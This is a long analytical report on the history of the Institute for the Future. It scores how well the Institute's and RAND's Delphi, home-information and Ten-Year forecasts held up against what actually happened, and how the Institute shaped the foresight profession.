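# The Institute for the Future: how its forecasts held up and how it shaped public and corporate foresight

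## From RAND to the Institute: expert-panel forecasts of computing and automation, 1964–1974

The Institute for the Future (IFTF) is a nonprofit research organisation in Palo Alto, California. It practises foresight, which is organised work on possible futures to help people make better decisions now. Frank Davidson, Olaf Helmer, Paul Baran, Arnold Kramish and Theodore Gordon founded it in 1968. Helmer and Baran came from the RAND Corporation, a think tank in Santa Monica that began as a research project for the US Air Force, and Gordon had been a consultant there. In a prospectus two years earlier, Helmer and others had proposed to explore the possible futures of the United States and the international community, work out which looked desirable, and find ways to make those more likely.

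The Institute opened in Middletown, Connecticut, and struggled at first. In 1970 Helmer took over from Davidson as its head, and the headquarters moved to Menlo Park, California. Roy Amara replaced Helmer in 1971 and ran the Institute until 1990.

To staff at the Institute, a forecast describes a possible future so that people can plan for it, while a prediction commits its author to one outcome. The distinction goes back to RAND, where Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) defined forecasting as "mapping out possible futures" and set it apart from predicting a single one. Their work can be checked because they also asked experts for the year by which each development had an even chance of happening, and for most of the computing items those years are long past.

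RAND conducted the 1964 study, so its hits and misses should not be counted as the Institute's. But Helmer and Gordon took the study's method with them to the Institute in Connecticut. Nobody seems to have systematically audited the Institute's own forecasts, so the RAND panels are the nearest thing to a test of the method it started with.

### The Delphi method

Gordon recalls in *The Delphi Method* that researchers at RAND considered experts more likely than other people to be right about their own field, particularly when the experts agreed. But they thought that in a conference room the loudest person might win, or someone might cling to an opinion because colleagues had already heard it. One early RAND project pooled the forecasts of horse-racing handicappers, which had the advantage that anyone could check them within a day.

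The Delphi method replaces a meeting of experts with a survey in several rounds. The experts answer anonymously, then see a summary of the group's answers and the reasons behind the unusual ones, and can revise their own.

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 of them answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half were RAND staff or consultants. The outsiders included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke and the physicist Dennis Gabor. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires, roughly two months apart.

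The science panel's first questionnaire asked for inventions that the world urgently needed and could have within 50 years. The replies were reduced to 49 items, among them "chemical control over heredity". In the second round, each expert divided 100 points of probability among a series of future periods for each item. Gordon and Helmer used these points to calculate the year by which each expert gave the item a 50% chance of being achieved. The median year for control over heredity was 1993, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1982 to 2033.

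They then narrowed the item to the correction of hereditary defects by molecular engineering and asked anyone with an outlying date to explain it. The median moved to 2000 and the middle half of the estimates to 1989–2015. In the last round, the panel saw the majority view and a minority objection that doctors would have to intervene in the embryo and would first need a way to grow one outside the womb. The median stayed at 2000 and the middle half narrowed to 1990–2010.

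This forecast held up well. In 2000 French doctors reported that gene therapy had restored the immune systems of infants with an inherited disorder. They had corrected cells from the children's bone marrow, so the obstacle the minority had foreseen did not arise.

Across all the repeated questions, the middle half of the final answers was typically five-eighths as wide as at the start. Some of this narrowing may have come from experts learning from one another, but the study's most famous computing item suggests that changes to the questions may also have contributed. Gordon and Helmer first asked the automation panel when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of those who replied said never. They then asked more precisely when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, with a middle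 half of 1985 to 2025. For the last round, they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions in printed English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the middle half narrowed to 1984–2000.

Gordon and Helmer offered this as an example of what clearer wording can achieve. But passing an IQ test is a far smaller achievement for a machine than becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, so a good part of the agreement came from changing the question. The respondents also changed between rounds. Ten automation questionnaires came back in the second round, 15 in the third and 19 in the fourth, and only 15% of that panel's participants answered all four rounds.

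### How the automation forecasts turned out

A dated forecast can be checked for whether the event happened and whether it happened near the predicted date. Mullins checked 435 old forecasts this way in *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts Final Report*. The spread of the experts' answers in the 1964 data can be used to decide how near is near enough. Gordon and Helmer found that this spread grew with distance. For an event with a median date *x* years away, the middle half of the panel typically gave answers between two-thirds of *x* and five-thirds of *x* years away. The range for an event with a median date of 1979 was therefore about 1974 to 1989, and for 1990 it was about 1981 to 2007. An event that happened after the end of its range came later than roughly three-quarters of the experts had predicted.

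Gordon and Helmer charted the automation items in order of median date and gave several of the dates in their text, so the others can be dated to within a few years. The table's verdicts on outcome and timing are new and apply this rule.

| Automation panel's forecast | Even-odds date | Happened by 2026? | Near the date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct links from stores to banks to check credit and record sales | 1974–1979 | Yes | Yes; electronic card authorisation began in the 1970s |
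| Office automation displacing 25% of the workforce | 1974–1979 | Depends on the reading | No |
| Automatic libraries that look up and reproduce material | 1974–1979 | Yes | Partly; searches of abstracts came in the 1970s, full text for most readers only with the web |
| Automated search of legal information | 1974–1979 | Yes | Yes; the Lexis service opened in 1973 |
| Translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | Yes | No; about 40 years late |
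| Machine interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979–1990 | Yes | In the laboratory yes, in everyday use no |
| Widespread robots for refuse collection, housework and sewer inspection | 1979–1990 | In part | No |
| A machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | Yes | No; over 30 years late |

The panel did well at forecasting when computers would store and retrieve records, but its dates were decades too early for machines that had to cope with language or a cluttered room. This pattern is more useful than a count of correct forecasts, which would depend heavily on how generously one reads the items.

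The office automation item is the most ambiguous. It forecast automation "leading to displacement of 25% of current work force", but left unclear whether a typist who becomes a receptionist counts as displaced, and whether the 25% is of all workers or only those in offices. If the panel meant a lasting loss of jobs, it was wrong, since US employment grew strongly through the 1970s and clerical work grew with it. If it meant that a quarter of workers would eventually do something other than what they did in 1964, it was right, but the forecast was obvious. Almost all the respondents regarded unemployment from automation as a very serious problem, and a third of them expected social upheaval. The rest thought countermeasures would prevent it, and rated new types of employment and retraining as the most promising. One respondent disagreed: "There is no relation between level of technology and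 level of employment." That view was closer to the truth for the period the panel had in mind.

The science panel expected automated translators between 1971 and 1975, and the automation panel expected grammatically correct translation a little later. Within two years, ALPAC (1966), a report to the US government on machine translation, recommended less funding for work on relatively short-term translation goals. Crude translation reached the public on the web in the late 1990s, but fluent translation between major languages arrived only with the neural networks of the mid-2010s.

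The IQ machine forecast dates from 1956 to 1973, the period Open Philanthropy (2016), a grantmaking organisation, identified as the peak of AI hype in its review of past AI predictions. The review also found that people commonly exaggerate the hype in the best-known predictions of those years. The panel's forecast fits that finding, since a quarter of the first answers were "never". Today's AI models read printed questions and diagrams and handle problems much harder than anything in an IQ test, so the event has happened, but well after the panel's upper quartile of 2000. Gordon and Helmer also asked for the year by which experts would be 90% confident that an event would have happened, and this was typically 1.8 times as far off as the even-odds year. For a 1990 forecast that means about 2011, and the event came after that year too.

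Later reviews by people close to the study are kinder. Gordon lists 13 forecasts as on target, including automated translation, centralised data banks and organ transplants, and five as big misses, including fusion power, a human landing on Mars and general immunisation against disease. Gordon does not check any of them against their forecast dates. Gordon calls the review cursory, and it is also generous. The science panel's 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts", with a median of 1975, appears in the later list as "more reliable weather forecasts", a claim so weak that it is hardly a forecast. Apart from translation, which the science panel had also forecast, neither list includes anything from the automation panel, so the review does not cover the IQ machine or the displacement of a quarter of the workforce. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a short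 retrospective for RAND, also counts translators and the loss of some jobs to robots among the predictions that came true, without checking their dates.

Just before leaving RAND, Helmer made bolder forecasts in *Prospects of Technological Progress* (1967), a paper for a conference in Tokyo. He sorted developments for the year 2000 into three grades of likelihood. The developments he called "virtually certain" included a world population above 5 billion, automated access to data banks and libraries, the near disappearance of cash, portable video telephones for people everywhere, and a permanent colony on the Moon. The population forecast was right, and the forecast about data banks and libraries was largely right. The other three had not happened by 2000, though video calls on portable phones became ordinary about a decade later.

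The next grade, "very probable", held six items. Five had clearly not arrived by 2000: competitive fusion power, regional weather control, large-scale ocean mining, immunisation against all bacterial and viral diseases, and highly intelligent machines working as collaborators of scientists. Such machines exist now, a quarter of a century late. Whether the sixth, artificial life in a test tube, had arrived depends on what counts as life. Events that a forecaster calls very probable should happen most of the time, but at most one of Helmer's six had happened by 2000.

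### The Institute's 1969 study and cross-impact analysis

In September 1969, Gordon and a colleague, R. H. Ament, completed the Institute's own counterpart to the RAND study, *Forecasts of Some Technological and Scientific Developments and Their Societal Consequences*. IFTF files it in its archive under "probability of occurrence", "probability distribution" and "cross impact matrix", so the early Institute was assigning probabilities to events, whatever its later reservations about prediction. Ament reviewed the 1964 forecasts in 1970, but it was too soon to test most of those on computing, because all but one of the 25 items on the automation chart had a median date of 1974 or later.

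The "cross impact matrix" was a response to a gap in Delphi, whose 1964 panels had dated each development as if it stood alone. Helmer had already complained in 1967 that this ignored how one development may make another more likely, by making it technically easier or by making people want it more. Cross-impact analysis adjusts the probability of each event in a set according to whether the others occur.

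A simple rule for the adjustment is

P′ = P + s · P(1 − P)

where P is the event's original probability, P′ the revised one, and s a number from −1 to 1 for how strongly the other event helps or hinders it. The factor P(1 − P) keeps the result between 0 and 1, and makes the largest changes to events that were most in doubt.

As an invented example, suppose a panel gives machine translation a 40% chance by some date and judges that a cut in research funding would hinder it with a strength of −0.5. If the cut comes, the chance falls to 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.28. If funding continues, and this helps with a strength of +0.5, the chance rises to 0.52. An analyst can then simulate the whole set of events many times on a computer and count how often each occurs. In each run, the computer draws at random whether each event happens and adjusts the chances of those remaining.

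The exercise can expose contradictions in a panel's estimates. The overall chance of translation must equal the average of its chances with and without a cut, weighted by how likely each case is. If the panel gives a cut an even chance, the average is 0.40, which matches its overall estimate. If it thinks a cut is only 20% likely, the average is 0.2 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.52, or about 0.47, and the panel must revise one of its estimates.

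That does improve consistency, but it may not improve accuracy, because the strengths are themselves expert guesses. The 25 events on the automation chart would need 600 such judgements, one for each ordered pair. History also runs only once, so nobody can observe how translation would have fared if its funding had continued.

### Sackman's critique

The 1964 report already contains much of the case against Delphi. Gordon and Helmer conceded that the panel's membership changed, that some members answered questions outside their competence, and that "perhaps even a majority" of the questions were ambiguous. They also acknowledged that using medians had been somewhat unfair to the lone dissenter, who may be right, and wished they had pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions.

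Gordon and Helmer did reject one objection, from a panelist who argued that a public forecast can change the outcome, so an honest forecast of such an event is circular. Let f(x) be the probability of the event once someone has announced that its probability is x. They replied that if the curve of f(x) against x has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, at a point where f(x) = x. A forecaster who announces that value has allowed for the effect of the announcement. The argument is logically sound, but it is little help to anyone scoring forecasts later. The founders of the Institute hoped to make good futures more likely and bad ones less likely, and a forecast of a bad outcome will look wrong if people heed it and prevent that outcome.

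A full critique of Delphi came from inside RAND. In *Delphi Assessment*, a report for the Air Force, Sackman (1974) judged the method by the standards psychologists apply to tests and questionnaires. Sackman concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that more rigorous survey methods should replace it except as an informal aid to thinking.

Gordon and Helmer had already defended Delphi ten years earlier, arguing that planners will rely on expert intuition anyway and that every complaint about Delphi applies with greater force to a committee around a table. This is a fair reason to prefer Delphi to committees, but not to other ways of forecasting. For example, the study's own population panel rejected a straight projection of past growth as too high, and settled on a median of about 5.1 billion people in 2000. Growth of 2% a year from the 1963 level,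 roughly the rate at the time, would have given 6.4 billion, much closer to the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. One case proves little, but Mullins also found, over a much larger set, that forecasts from trends were more accurate than those from expert opinion.

Gordon later conceded part of Sackman's criticism. He writes that the results of a Delphi do not predict what a larger population, or even a different panel, would say, and that the method's value lies in the ideas and arguments it brings out. Delphi has thrived in that role. A search of one database of scholarly publications in September 2008 found 105 on Delphi studies, with health sciences the largest field by far. In one of them, 28 experts from 12 countries used the method to agree on a standard definition of low back pain, which required no forecast.

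## Forecasts of computer networks and home information services, 1970–1985

In 1970 two of the Institute's researchers, Paul Baran and Andrew Lipinski, asked a panel of experts which services people might one day receive at home over a two-way communications line. At RAND in the early 1960s, Baran had worked out packet switching, in which a network carries a message as small blocks that travel separately. The internet still works this way. The Institute returned to the subject in 1982 with a larger study of home information systems. Both studies describe today's online life well, but most of the dates they predicted were far too early.

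### Baran's survey of home services

Roger W. Hough and Associates' *Pilot Study to Develop a Methodology to Forecast Canadian Demand* (1979), a consultants' report for the Canadian government, describes how the survey worked. AT&T, which then ran most of the American telephone system, paid about $250,000 for the survey. Baran and Lipinski used the Delphi method. Because each panelist had to answer questions about every service, the two researchers limited the list to 30 services they judged sensible. They used the answers to estimate the market for each service, and Baran sorted the services into six groups, including education, entertainment and shopping.

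Baran (1975), in *Broad-Band Interactive Communication Services to the Home*, estimated that the industry would essentially start in 1980 and grow to $20 billion a year. The title of Baran's 1971 report on the same market, listed in the Institute for the Future archive, covers the years 1970–1990, so 1990 is a reasonable year for checking the forecast. The United States had roughly 93 million households that year, so $20 billion would have been about $18 a month per household. Carey (1991), in *The Market for New Residential Services*, reported that only about one million households subscribed to a commercial videotex service in December 1990. At $18 a month, they would have spent about $216 million a year, or 1% of the forecast. The shortfall would be larger if Baran's estimate was in 1970 dollars.

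Baran gave a single starting date, 1980, for the whole industry, so the table compares the arrival dates of six of the services with that year. The arrival dates are this report's own estimates. They mark when a service became common in American homes, usually years after a company first offered it.

| Service on the list | What the panel read | Ordinary in homes | Years after 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
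| Household mail | Letters sent between home fax machines | About 2000, as email | 20 |
| Shopping | Programs that show goods, prices and delivery times | Mid-2000s | 25 |
| Banking | Money orders, transfers and advice | Late 2000s | Nearly 30 |
| Dedicated newspaper | Pages arranged to suit the reader's preferences | Late 2000s | Nearly 30 |
| Films from a video library | A choice of all plays and movies | Mid-2010s | 35 |
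| Paid work at home | Video and fax in place of a manager's routine contacts | 2020 | 40 |

Baran noticed the delay early. The 1975 paper came with a second article explaining why nothing had happened in the five years since the survey. Baran also pointed out that the total market was large but each household would bring in little revenue each month, which made it hard for any one service to pay for a new line into the home. The internet eventually avoided this problem by carrying all the services over one connection, at first the telephone line people already had.

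Roger W. Hough and Associates also blamed the method, arguing that Delphi panels usually consist of technical experts, who rarely know much about what customers will buy. Elton (1991), in *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services*, added that people who become experts in a field may have a stake in its rapid growth. Elton thought the hardest part of such a forecast was allowing for the chance that a new service would find no significant demand at all. A sum of 30 market estimates will be too high unless it allows for the services that fail.

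### The page that the Institute republished in 2011

When Baran died in 2011, the Institute released a page from a 1971 report, *Toward a Study of Future Urban High-Capacity Telecommunications Systems*. Its tribute, *Forecasting the Internet*, credits him with forecasting online shopping, news and banking. It also traces the project to a grant from ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, to build a prototype of the Arpanet, the internet's forerunner. This account of the grant is puzzling because the Arpanet had been running since 1969.

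The page is headed "Brief descriptions of potential home information services", and its wording matches the list that Roger W. Hough and Associates reprinted from the AT&T survey. The experts in that survey read these descriptions before they answered. The forecasts were the dates and market sizes drawn from their answers, and they did badly. The descriptions give no dates or probabilities, so a service on the page can only have arrived or not arrived yet.

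Readers were still impressed in 2011, when one of the Institute's research directors posted extracts on the popular blog Boing Boing under the title *Prophecies of the Internet, 1971*. One reader scored the page "30 of 30". Another objected that it is fairly easy to list possible uses of a new technology and much harder to say how it will affect everything else. A third said the list had nothing about user-generated content, which is nearly right. Baran's list included letters and messages between people, but no way to publish anything for strangers.

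To calculate a hit rate, somebody has to choose the forecasts without knowing how they turned out and count the failures too, so even a perfect score on forecasts chosen afterwards would not be a hit rate. Suppose an organisation publishes 100 pages of ten forecasts each, and every forecast has a 30% chance of coming true. On average, about one page will have seven or more hits by luck alone. If the organisation later republishes that page, its forecasters will look far more accurate than they were.

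A fairer sample would include other reports that Baran worked on in 1971. IFTF lists *The Future of the Telephone Industry, 1970–1985*, written with Lipinski for AT&T, and *The Future of Newsprint, 1970–2000*. Any dated forecasts in these reports could now be scored, but the 2011 tribute includes neither report. Sampling the whole archive would take some effort because digital copies of the Institute's Special Reports are under embargo for 75 years, according to Stanford University's catalogue entry for Johansen, Nyhan and Plummer's *Teletext and Videotex in North America* (1980). Researchers can read those reports only in Stanford's reading room.

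In 1970 Hough led a study at SRI, a contract research organisation in Menlo Park, that produced a list like Baran's. It had some 400 possible services, including banking, education and library services. The SRI team warned that many might never exist. Nine years later Hough found that businesses had adopted a great many, while homes had almost none except burglar and fire alarms and a few bank transactions by telephone.

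### Experiments with computer conferencing

In the 1970s the Institute also built network software and studied the people who used it. Jacques Vallee, Robert Johansen and others developed FORUM, which let people type messages into a shared discussion, either at the same time or whenever it suited them. A later system was called PLANET. The Online Archive of California's *Institute for the Future*, a guide to Stanford's collection, lists five volumes from the project between 1974 and 1978. The first covers FORUM's design, and the last covers its effects on working patterns.

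This work was experimental, so it contains no forecasts to score. The researchers had real groups use the system and collected usage statistics, including a full year's for PLANET. Two of the experiments took place at NASA, and several papers dealt with geologists. One paper from 1976 concerned remote viewing, the supposed psychic ability to see distant places. *Meeting through your computer*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 1977, describes how 15 scientists from the US Geological Survey and three national laboratories used a computer conference to work out how to model the effects of mines and power plants on western states.

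Scattered specialists could hold a working discussion over a network years before most people had heard of email. The researchers seem to have become more cautious about how far this would spread, judging by their titles, which include *Learning the Limits of Teleconferencing* (1977) and *Electronic Meetings: Utopian Dreams and Complex Realities* (1978).

The conferencing researchers had picked the right subject, though, because many people later wanted to use networks to talk to one another. Most of Baran's 30 services deliver content. Elton notes that companies also first saw videotex as a way to deliver prepared content, but that communication among users turned out to be very important.

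### The 1982 study of teletext and videotex

By 1980 companies in several countries were trying to put text on home screens. Teletext sent pages in one direction, broadcast along with the television signal. Videotex usually ran over a telephone line or cable and let the user send requests back. The US National Science Foundation paid the Institute to assess both, and John Tydeman, Hubert Lipinski and colleagues published the results as a book in June 1982.

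The book contains several forecasts with numbers and dates:

- Close to 40% of American households could use teletext by the early 1990s, as reported by Walton (1982), in *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned*.
- Homes with two-way cable would grow from 60,000 in 1981 to 10 million by 1990, according to Library Systems Newsletter's *Two-way cable growth forecast* (1982).
- Some 40% of households would have two-way videotex by the end of the century, as The New York Times reported on 14 June 1982 under the headline "Study Says Technology Could Transform Society".

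The cable forecast required growth of about 77% a year for nine years, which was ambitious but had precedents. According to figures compiled by Roger W. Hough and Associates, the numbers of telephones and cars in the United States each grew by about 50% a year in their first decade, and the number of television sets grew by 190% a year.

American videotex soon failed as a business. Viewtron, a joint venture of the newspaper group Knight Ridder and AT&T, opened in Miami in October 1983. According to Poynter (2003), customers had to buy a terminal for $600 to $900, then pay $12 a month and $1 an hour for the telephone line. Viewtron had 2,700 subscribers after a year, and Knight Ridder closed it in March 1986 after spending more than $50 million. Keyfax, a similar venture in Chicago, attracted only a few hundred subscribers, according to MIT Technology Review.

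The newspaper company Times Mirror closed its service, Gateway, a few months after Viewtron. Its managing editor explained why in AJR's *The Videotex Debacle* (1994). Times Mirror had first tested the service free in 300 households, so the test showed little about what people would pay for. Once Gateway began charging, about 60% of subscribers left each month. Advertisers were reluctant, and those who did buy space wanted exact copies of their logos, which took so long to load that subscribers were furious. The Institute's team had foreseen this weakness, as they thought the speed of adoption would depend above all on persuading advertisers.

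Other forecasters did no better. The Department of Communications' 1982 *Videotex Market Forecast (1981-1990)* collected American forecasts for 1990 that ranged from 2.9 million to 45 million terminals. Those totals include some business terminals, but even the lowest was nearly three times the number of households that subscribed.

### Grading the use, the technology or the date

The 1982 study was most accurate about how people would use the systems. Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today's digital world* credits it with foreseeing more work at home, news tailored to the reader, home banking and music on demand. The study also warned that the systems would carry information about a household's habits out of the home. It was wrong about politics, where it imagined regular electronic referendums and voters organising online behind perhaps hundreds of slates instead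 of two parties. Pew chose these examples in 2014, so its list does not give a hit rate either, though it does include misses.

Whether the technology forecast held up depends on the definition of videotex. If videotex means a decoder attached to a television, the forecast failed. Teletext became common in Britain but never in the United States. But Library Systems Newsletter's *Videotex interest remains high* (1982) notes that the Institute also used the word for any system that provides electronic information to the home, including CompuServe, an online service for owners of personal computers. By that definition the web is videotex and the forecast was right, but the definition is so broad that almost any system that could have succeeded would have confirmed it.

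The Institute's forecasts for the earlier dates were badly wrong. Hardly any American homes used teletext in the early 1990s, and cable internet did not reach 10 million subscribers until about 2002. Its later forecast, of 40% of households by the end of the century, looks excellent if the internet counts. In US Census Bureau surveys, 26.2% of households had internet access at home in December 1998 and 41.5% in August 2000.

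That match may be partly luck, because the path to it was so different from the one the team expected. The team also wrote that in 1998 the service might not be in every home but was "probably in a neighbor's home", which was too vague to be easily proved wrong. With 26.2% of households online, a family with three neighbours had about a 60% chance that at least one was connected, assuming each household chose independently. For a newspaper company deciding whether to invest in 1982, the early dates mattered much more than the one for 2000.

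### Amara's law

Roy Amara, who ran the Institute through most of this period, is usually credited with the maxim now called Amara's law, that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Its original source is uncertain, and writers tend to quote it without citing a dated text by Amara. The idea is older than the Institute. In *Libraries of the Future* (1965), J. C. R. Licklider, who had run ARPA's computing research office, repeated what he called a modern maxim, that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten.

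The first half of the law fits these cases well. Baran's 1980 start, the companies' hopes for 1990 and the Institute's cable forecast were all far too optimistic. The second half fits less well. The forecast of 40% by the end of the century was about right, and the Institute's team hardly underestimated the technology's effects on family life and public education, which Walton reports it expected to change dramatically within 20 years. But the team and Baran did not foresee how much ordinary users would publish for strangers.

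The law is also very hard to test, because the short run has no defined length. Any technology that disappoints at first and succeeds later will seem to confirm it. People who quote the law rarely mention cases like American teletext, which disappointed and then disappeared.

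## The Institute beside RAND, SRI and Global Business Network, 1975–2026

When the teletext study came out in 1982, the Institute had been selling companies a regular forecast for four years. It had started out working mainly on public questions, and Connecticut, where it had its first offices, was an early subject. The Online Archive of California lists a 1969 summary of long-range forecasting methods for the state, a simulation game for studying state policies, and a 1970 report on Connecticut's prospects to the year 2000. In 1972 Helmer wrote *On the Future State of the Union* in the format of the president's annual address to Congress.

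Companies were also customers. AT&T, for example, paid for the home services survey. In 1975 the Institute set up a standing arrangement for such clients, the Corporate Associates Program, which helped private organisations interpret trends and their long-term consequences. The Ten-Year Forecast took over as the main report to clients in 1978, but the program lasted until 2001.

Herbert Smith, a sociologist who wrote about the forecasting industry in the 1980s, noticed that a proprietary report had replaced the open State of the Union format. Smith attributed the change to scarce public money, which he said had led the Institute to concentrate on business.

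The dates fit this only loosely. *Has Futurism Failed?* (Rejeski and Olson, 2006) puts the high point of American interest in foresight at about 1980. By 1975 the Congressional Research Service had a futures group with five analysts, and in 1977 President Carter ordered a study of world population, resources and environment to the end of the century. Congress did not lose its futures group until the early 1980s, and it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. So the Institute turned to companies while Washington's interest was still rising. Smith may still be right, because a government that hires its own analysts need not pay outside ones. But the National Science Foundation did pay for the teletext study, so public funding had not ended altogether.

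In a 1984 article in the journal *Futures*, Roy Amara described the field as "in a state of abeyance" and argued that it should focus mainly on the public sector over the next decade, because the need was greater there. In 2024, the Institute earned 99% of its $8.9 million revenue from fees for services and 0.2% from contributions, which include grants, according to tax filings collected by ProPublica's *Nonprofit Explorer*. Some of the fees may come from governments, so the corporate share is unclear.

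### Four ways of selling foresight

SRI sold foresight by subscription before the Institute did, through the Long Range Planning Service it had offered companies since 1958. SRI also did more speculative work. Rejeski and Olson describe how Willis Harman combined systems theory with sociology there and persuaded the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the scholar of myth Joseph Campbell to meditate on the future.

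Peter Schwartz, Jay Ogilvy, Stewart Brand, Napier Collyns and Lawrence Wilkinson founded Global Business Network (GBN) in California in 1987. Schwartz had worked at SRI and then run scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Shell's planners had taken scenario planning from Herman Kahn, who used scenarios at RAND to confront military planners with the possible results of their decisions.

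A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, and planners normally write several. In the version GBN made popular, a team picks the two uncertainties that matter most to a decision and combines two outcomes for each into four scenarios. A newspaper company considering videotex in 1982 might have chosen whether households would pay for text on a screen and whether advertisers would buy space there. If an expensive national service made money only in the scenario where both happened, the company would have had a reason to start with a small trial that charged real prices. The company could not have learned from the exercise how likely that scenario was.

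The consulting firm Monitor bought GBN in 2000. Monitor went bankrupt in 2012, Deloitte bought its business in January 2013, and GBN then stopped operating as a separate organisation.

| Organisation | Main contribution | Main buyers | How they paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Delphi and Kahn's scenarios | The US Air Force, later other public bodies | Research contracts |
| SRI | Forecasting that drew on sociology and systems theory | Government agencies and companies | Contracts and subscriptions |
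| The Institute | Cross-impact analysis, research on computer conferencing, later maps and games | Companies, governments and foundations | Grants and contracts, then also memberships and training |
| GBN | Scenario planning adapted from Shell | Mostly large companies | Memberships, consulting and training |

RAND had the strongest claim to having invented new methods, while GBN did the most to make one method usable by ordinary strategy departments. The Institute falls between them. It developed some techniques of its own but survived by selling companies a regular supply of ideas about the coming decade.

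### Methods and people that spread

On its *What We Do* page, the Institute calls its co-founder Helmer the inventor of the Delphi method. Helmer developed the method with colleagues at RAND, so RAND deserves most of the credit for its later success. Cross-impact analysis is a better example of the Institute's own influence. Helmer and Selwyn Enzer, another of its early researchers, moved to the University of Southern California and developed a computer model that used the technique to generate scenarios. Battelle, a contract research organisation in Ohio, then built a version for its own clients.

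People also moved between these organisations. Gordon left the Institute in 1971 to start The Futures Group, a consultancy in Connecticut. Marina Gorbis, the Institute's executive director since 2006, came from SRI. She worked on international development there, according to the World Economic Forum's *Marina Gorbis*, so she may not have brought any forecasting methods with her. GBN's co-founder Lawrence Wilkinson later chaired the Institute's board. Paul Saffo, a forecaster who spent many years at the Institute, now teaches forecasting at Stanford, according to the National Academies' *Paul Saffo* (2026).

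This is good evidence that the Institute helped to create a profession, but not that the profession's forecasts are accurate. The two claims are easily confused. The Conference Board's *Dr. Bob Johansen*, a speaker's biography of the sociologist who joined the Institute in 1973, calls him a master forecaster who has "outlived his forecasts more than three times over". Anyone who has made ten-year forecasts for more than 30 years has done that, whether or not the forecasts were accurate.

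### What members buy

The Institute's membership programme is now called Vantage. Under the *IFTF Vantage Terms & Conditions* (2024), a member organisation can send two people to the annual Ten-Year Forecast summit. It also gets up to six hours of coaching and one place on a training course, and up to 100 of its employees can use a database of "signals", or early signs of change. Members must keep the reports confidential, though the Institute says it tries to publish its research.

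Published counts of members vary. GreatNonprofits reports over 20 clients for the Ten-Year Forecast, Cause IQ's *Program areas at Institute for the Future* over 40 members for Vantage, and InfluenceWatch over 50 partners. These counts show that a few dozen organisations at a time thought the service worth paying for, but they are undated and may cover different programmes, so they do not establish growth. Renewal rates and evidence of how members used the forecasts would be more informative.

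The Institute argues for the service by pointing to the harm of being unprepared. Its *Future Readiness Playbook* (2024) says that many organisations' situations give ample evidence of the harm done by failing to organise for the future. Even if this is true, it does not show that paying members were any better prepared. Showing that would require comparing them with similar organisations that never joined.

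### Decisions that may have changed

Of the kinds of influence a forecast can have, a changed decision is the hardest to establish. The field's most famous example is Shell. Rejeski and Olson credit its scenarios with leading it to diversify its oil supplies before the embargo of 1973–74 and preparing it better than its competitors for the price collapse of the 1980s. The claim is specific, but much of the story comes from Shell's former planners, some of whom went on to sell scenario planning, and nobody can observe what Shell would have done without the scenarios.

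The Institute has no case as well known. AT&T bought Baran's survey in 1970 and later became a partner in Viewtron, a videotex service that opened in 1983 and proved costly. Both the survey and the service concerned home information, but that is not enough to show that one influenced the other.

The Institute's clearest recent public role was supporting the research and meetings of California's Future of Work Commission, which Governor Gavin Newsom set up in 2019. The goals in the commission's final report, published in March 2021, included ending working poverty and creating a new system of worker benefits. A union president and a McKinsey partner chaired the commission, and unions had campaigned for similar measures for years, so the Institute's effect on the recommendations is unknown. Its effect on any later law is even less clear.

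Elsewhere, the testimony usually comes from the Institute or its clients. Clients can truthfully report that a workshop changed their thinking and still be poor judges of whether it changed their actions.

### The 2005 Ten-Year Forecast

The Institute for the Future's *2005 Map of the Decade* (2005), a large poster that accompanied the Ten-Year Forecast, covers the years to 2015 and allows a more direct test. Most of its entries are too vague to score, such as the forecast that physical places would begin to become "aware". The written forecast was no more precise in its aims. In a summary quoted by the blog *4site* in December 2005, the Institute described it as a set of ten forecasts about whether human sociability could help people make peace with the planet's limits.

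A few entries have a number, a date or a clear outcome. The new verdicts below are based on whether each event had happened by the date given, or by the end of 2015 if no date was given.

| Forecast on the 2005 map | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of humanity will live in cities | The world passed this mark around 2007 | Right, but UN projections already showed it |
| By the end of 2005, Chinese-language internet users will be two-thirds as numerous as English-language users | Mainland China had about 111 million users, and the United States alone had roughly 200 million | Wrong |
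| By 2015, Chinese speakers online will outnumber English speakers by 30% | They did among native speakers, but not if English includes people who use it as a second language | Depends on the definition |
| People will create and program their own radio-frequency (RFID) tags for photos, art and family treasures | Shops and warehouses used such tags in huge numbers, but few households programmed any | Wrong |
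| Health indicators "may well" decline, with longevity falling in some regions | US life expectancy fell in 2015 | Right, but hard to get wrong |

The mistake about Chinese users is surprising, because the deadline was the end of the year in which the Institute published the map. The health forecast was easy to get right, since longevity falls in some region in most decades. Five forecasts are too few to calculate a useful hit rate, and the most confident of the successful forecasts came from the United Nations.

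The map also had ten "artifacts from the future", trading cards with imagined scenes from 2015. On one, avian flu has killed many people and survivors visit online memorials. On another, a city taxes music with restrictive copyright. The Institute meant the cards to start conversations, so it would be wrong to count the tax as a failed prediction, or to count a card as a success when something like it happens.

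The press article *Predictions About The Last Decade, From Futurists In 2005* (2015) looked back at the Institute's full 86-page forecast, which a blogger reposted that January. The reviewer found some of it surprisingly accurate and credited the Institute with predicting smartphones, wearable devices, podcasting, the sharing economy and social networks. Social bookmarking, in which users share lists of web links, had not grown as forecast. Many technologies that the Institute's timeline placed from 2009 onwards were still at an early stage, including human exoskeletons, smart roads, holographic displays and brain chips. As with the RAND and home services forecasts, the dates were too early, and several of these technologies are still not common in 2026.

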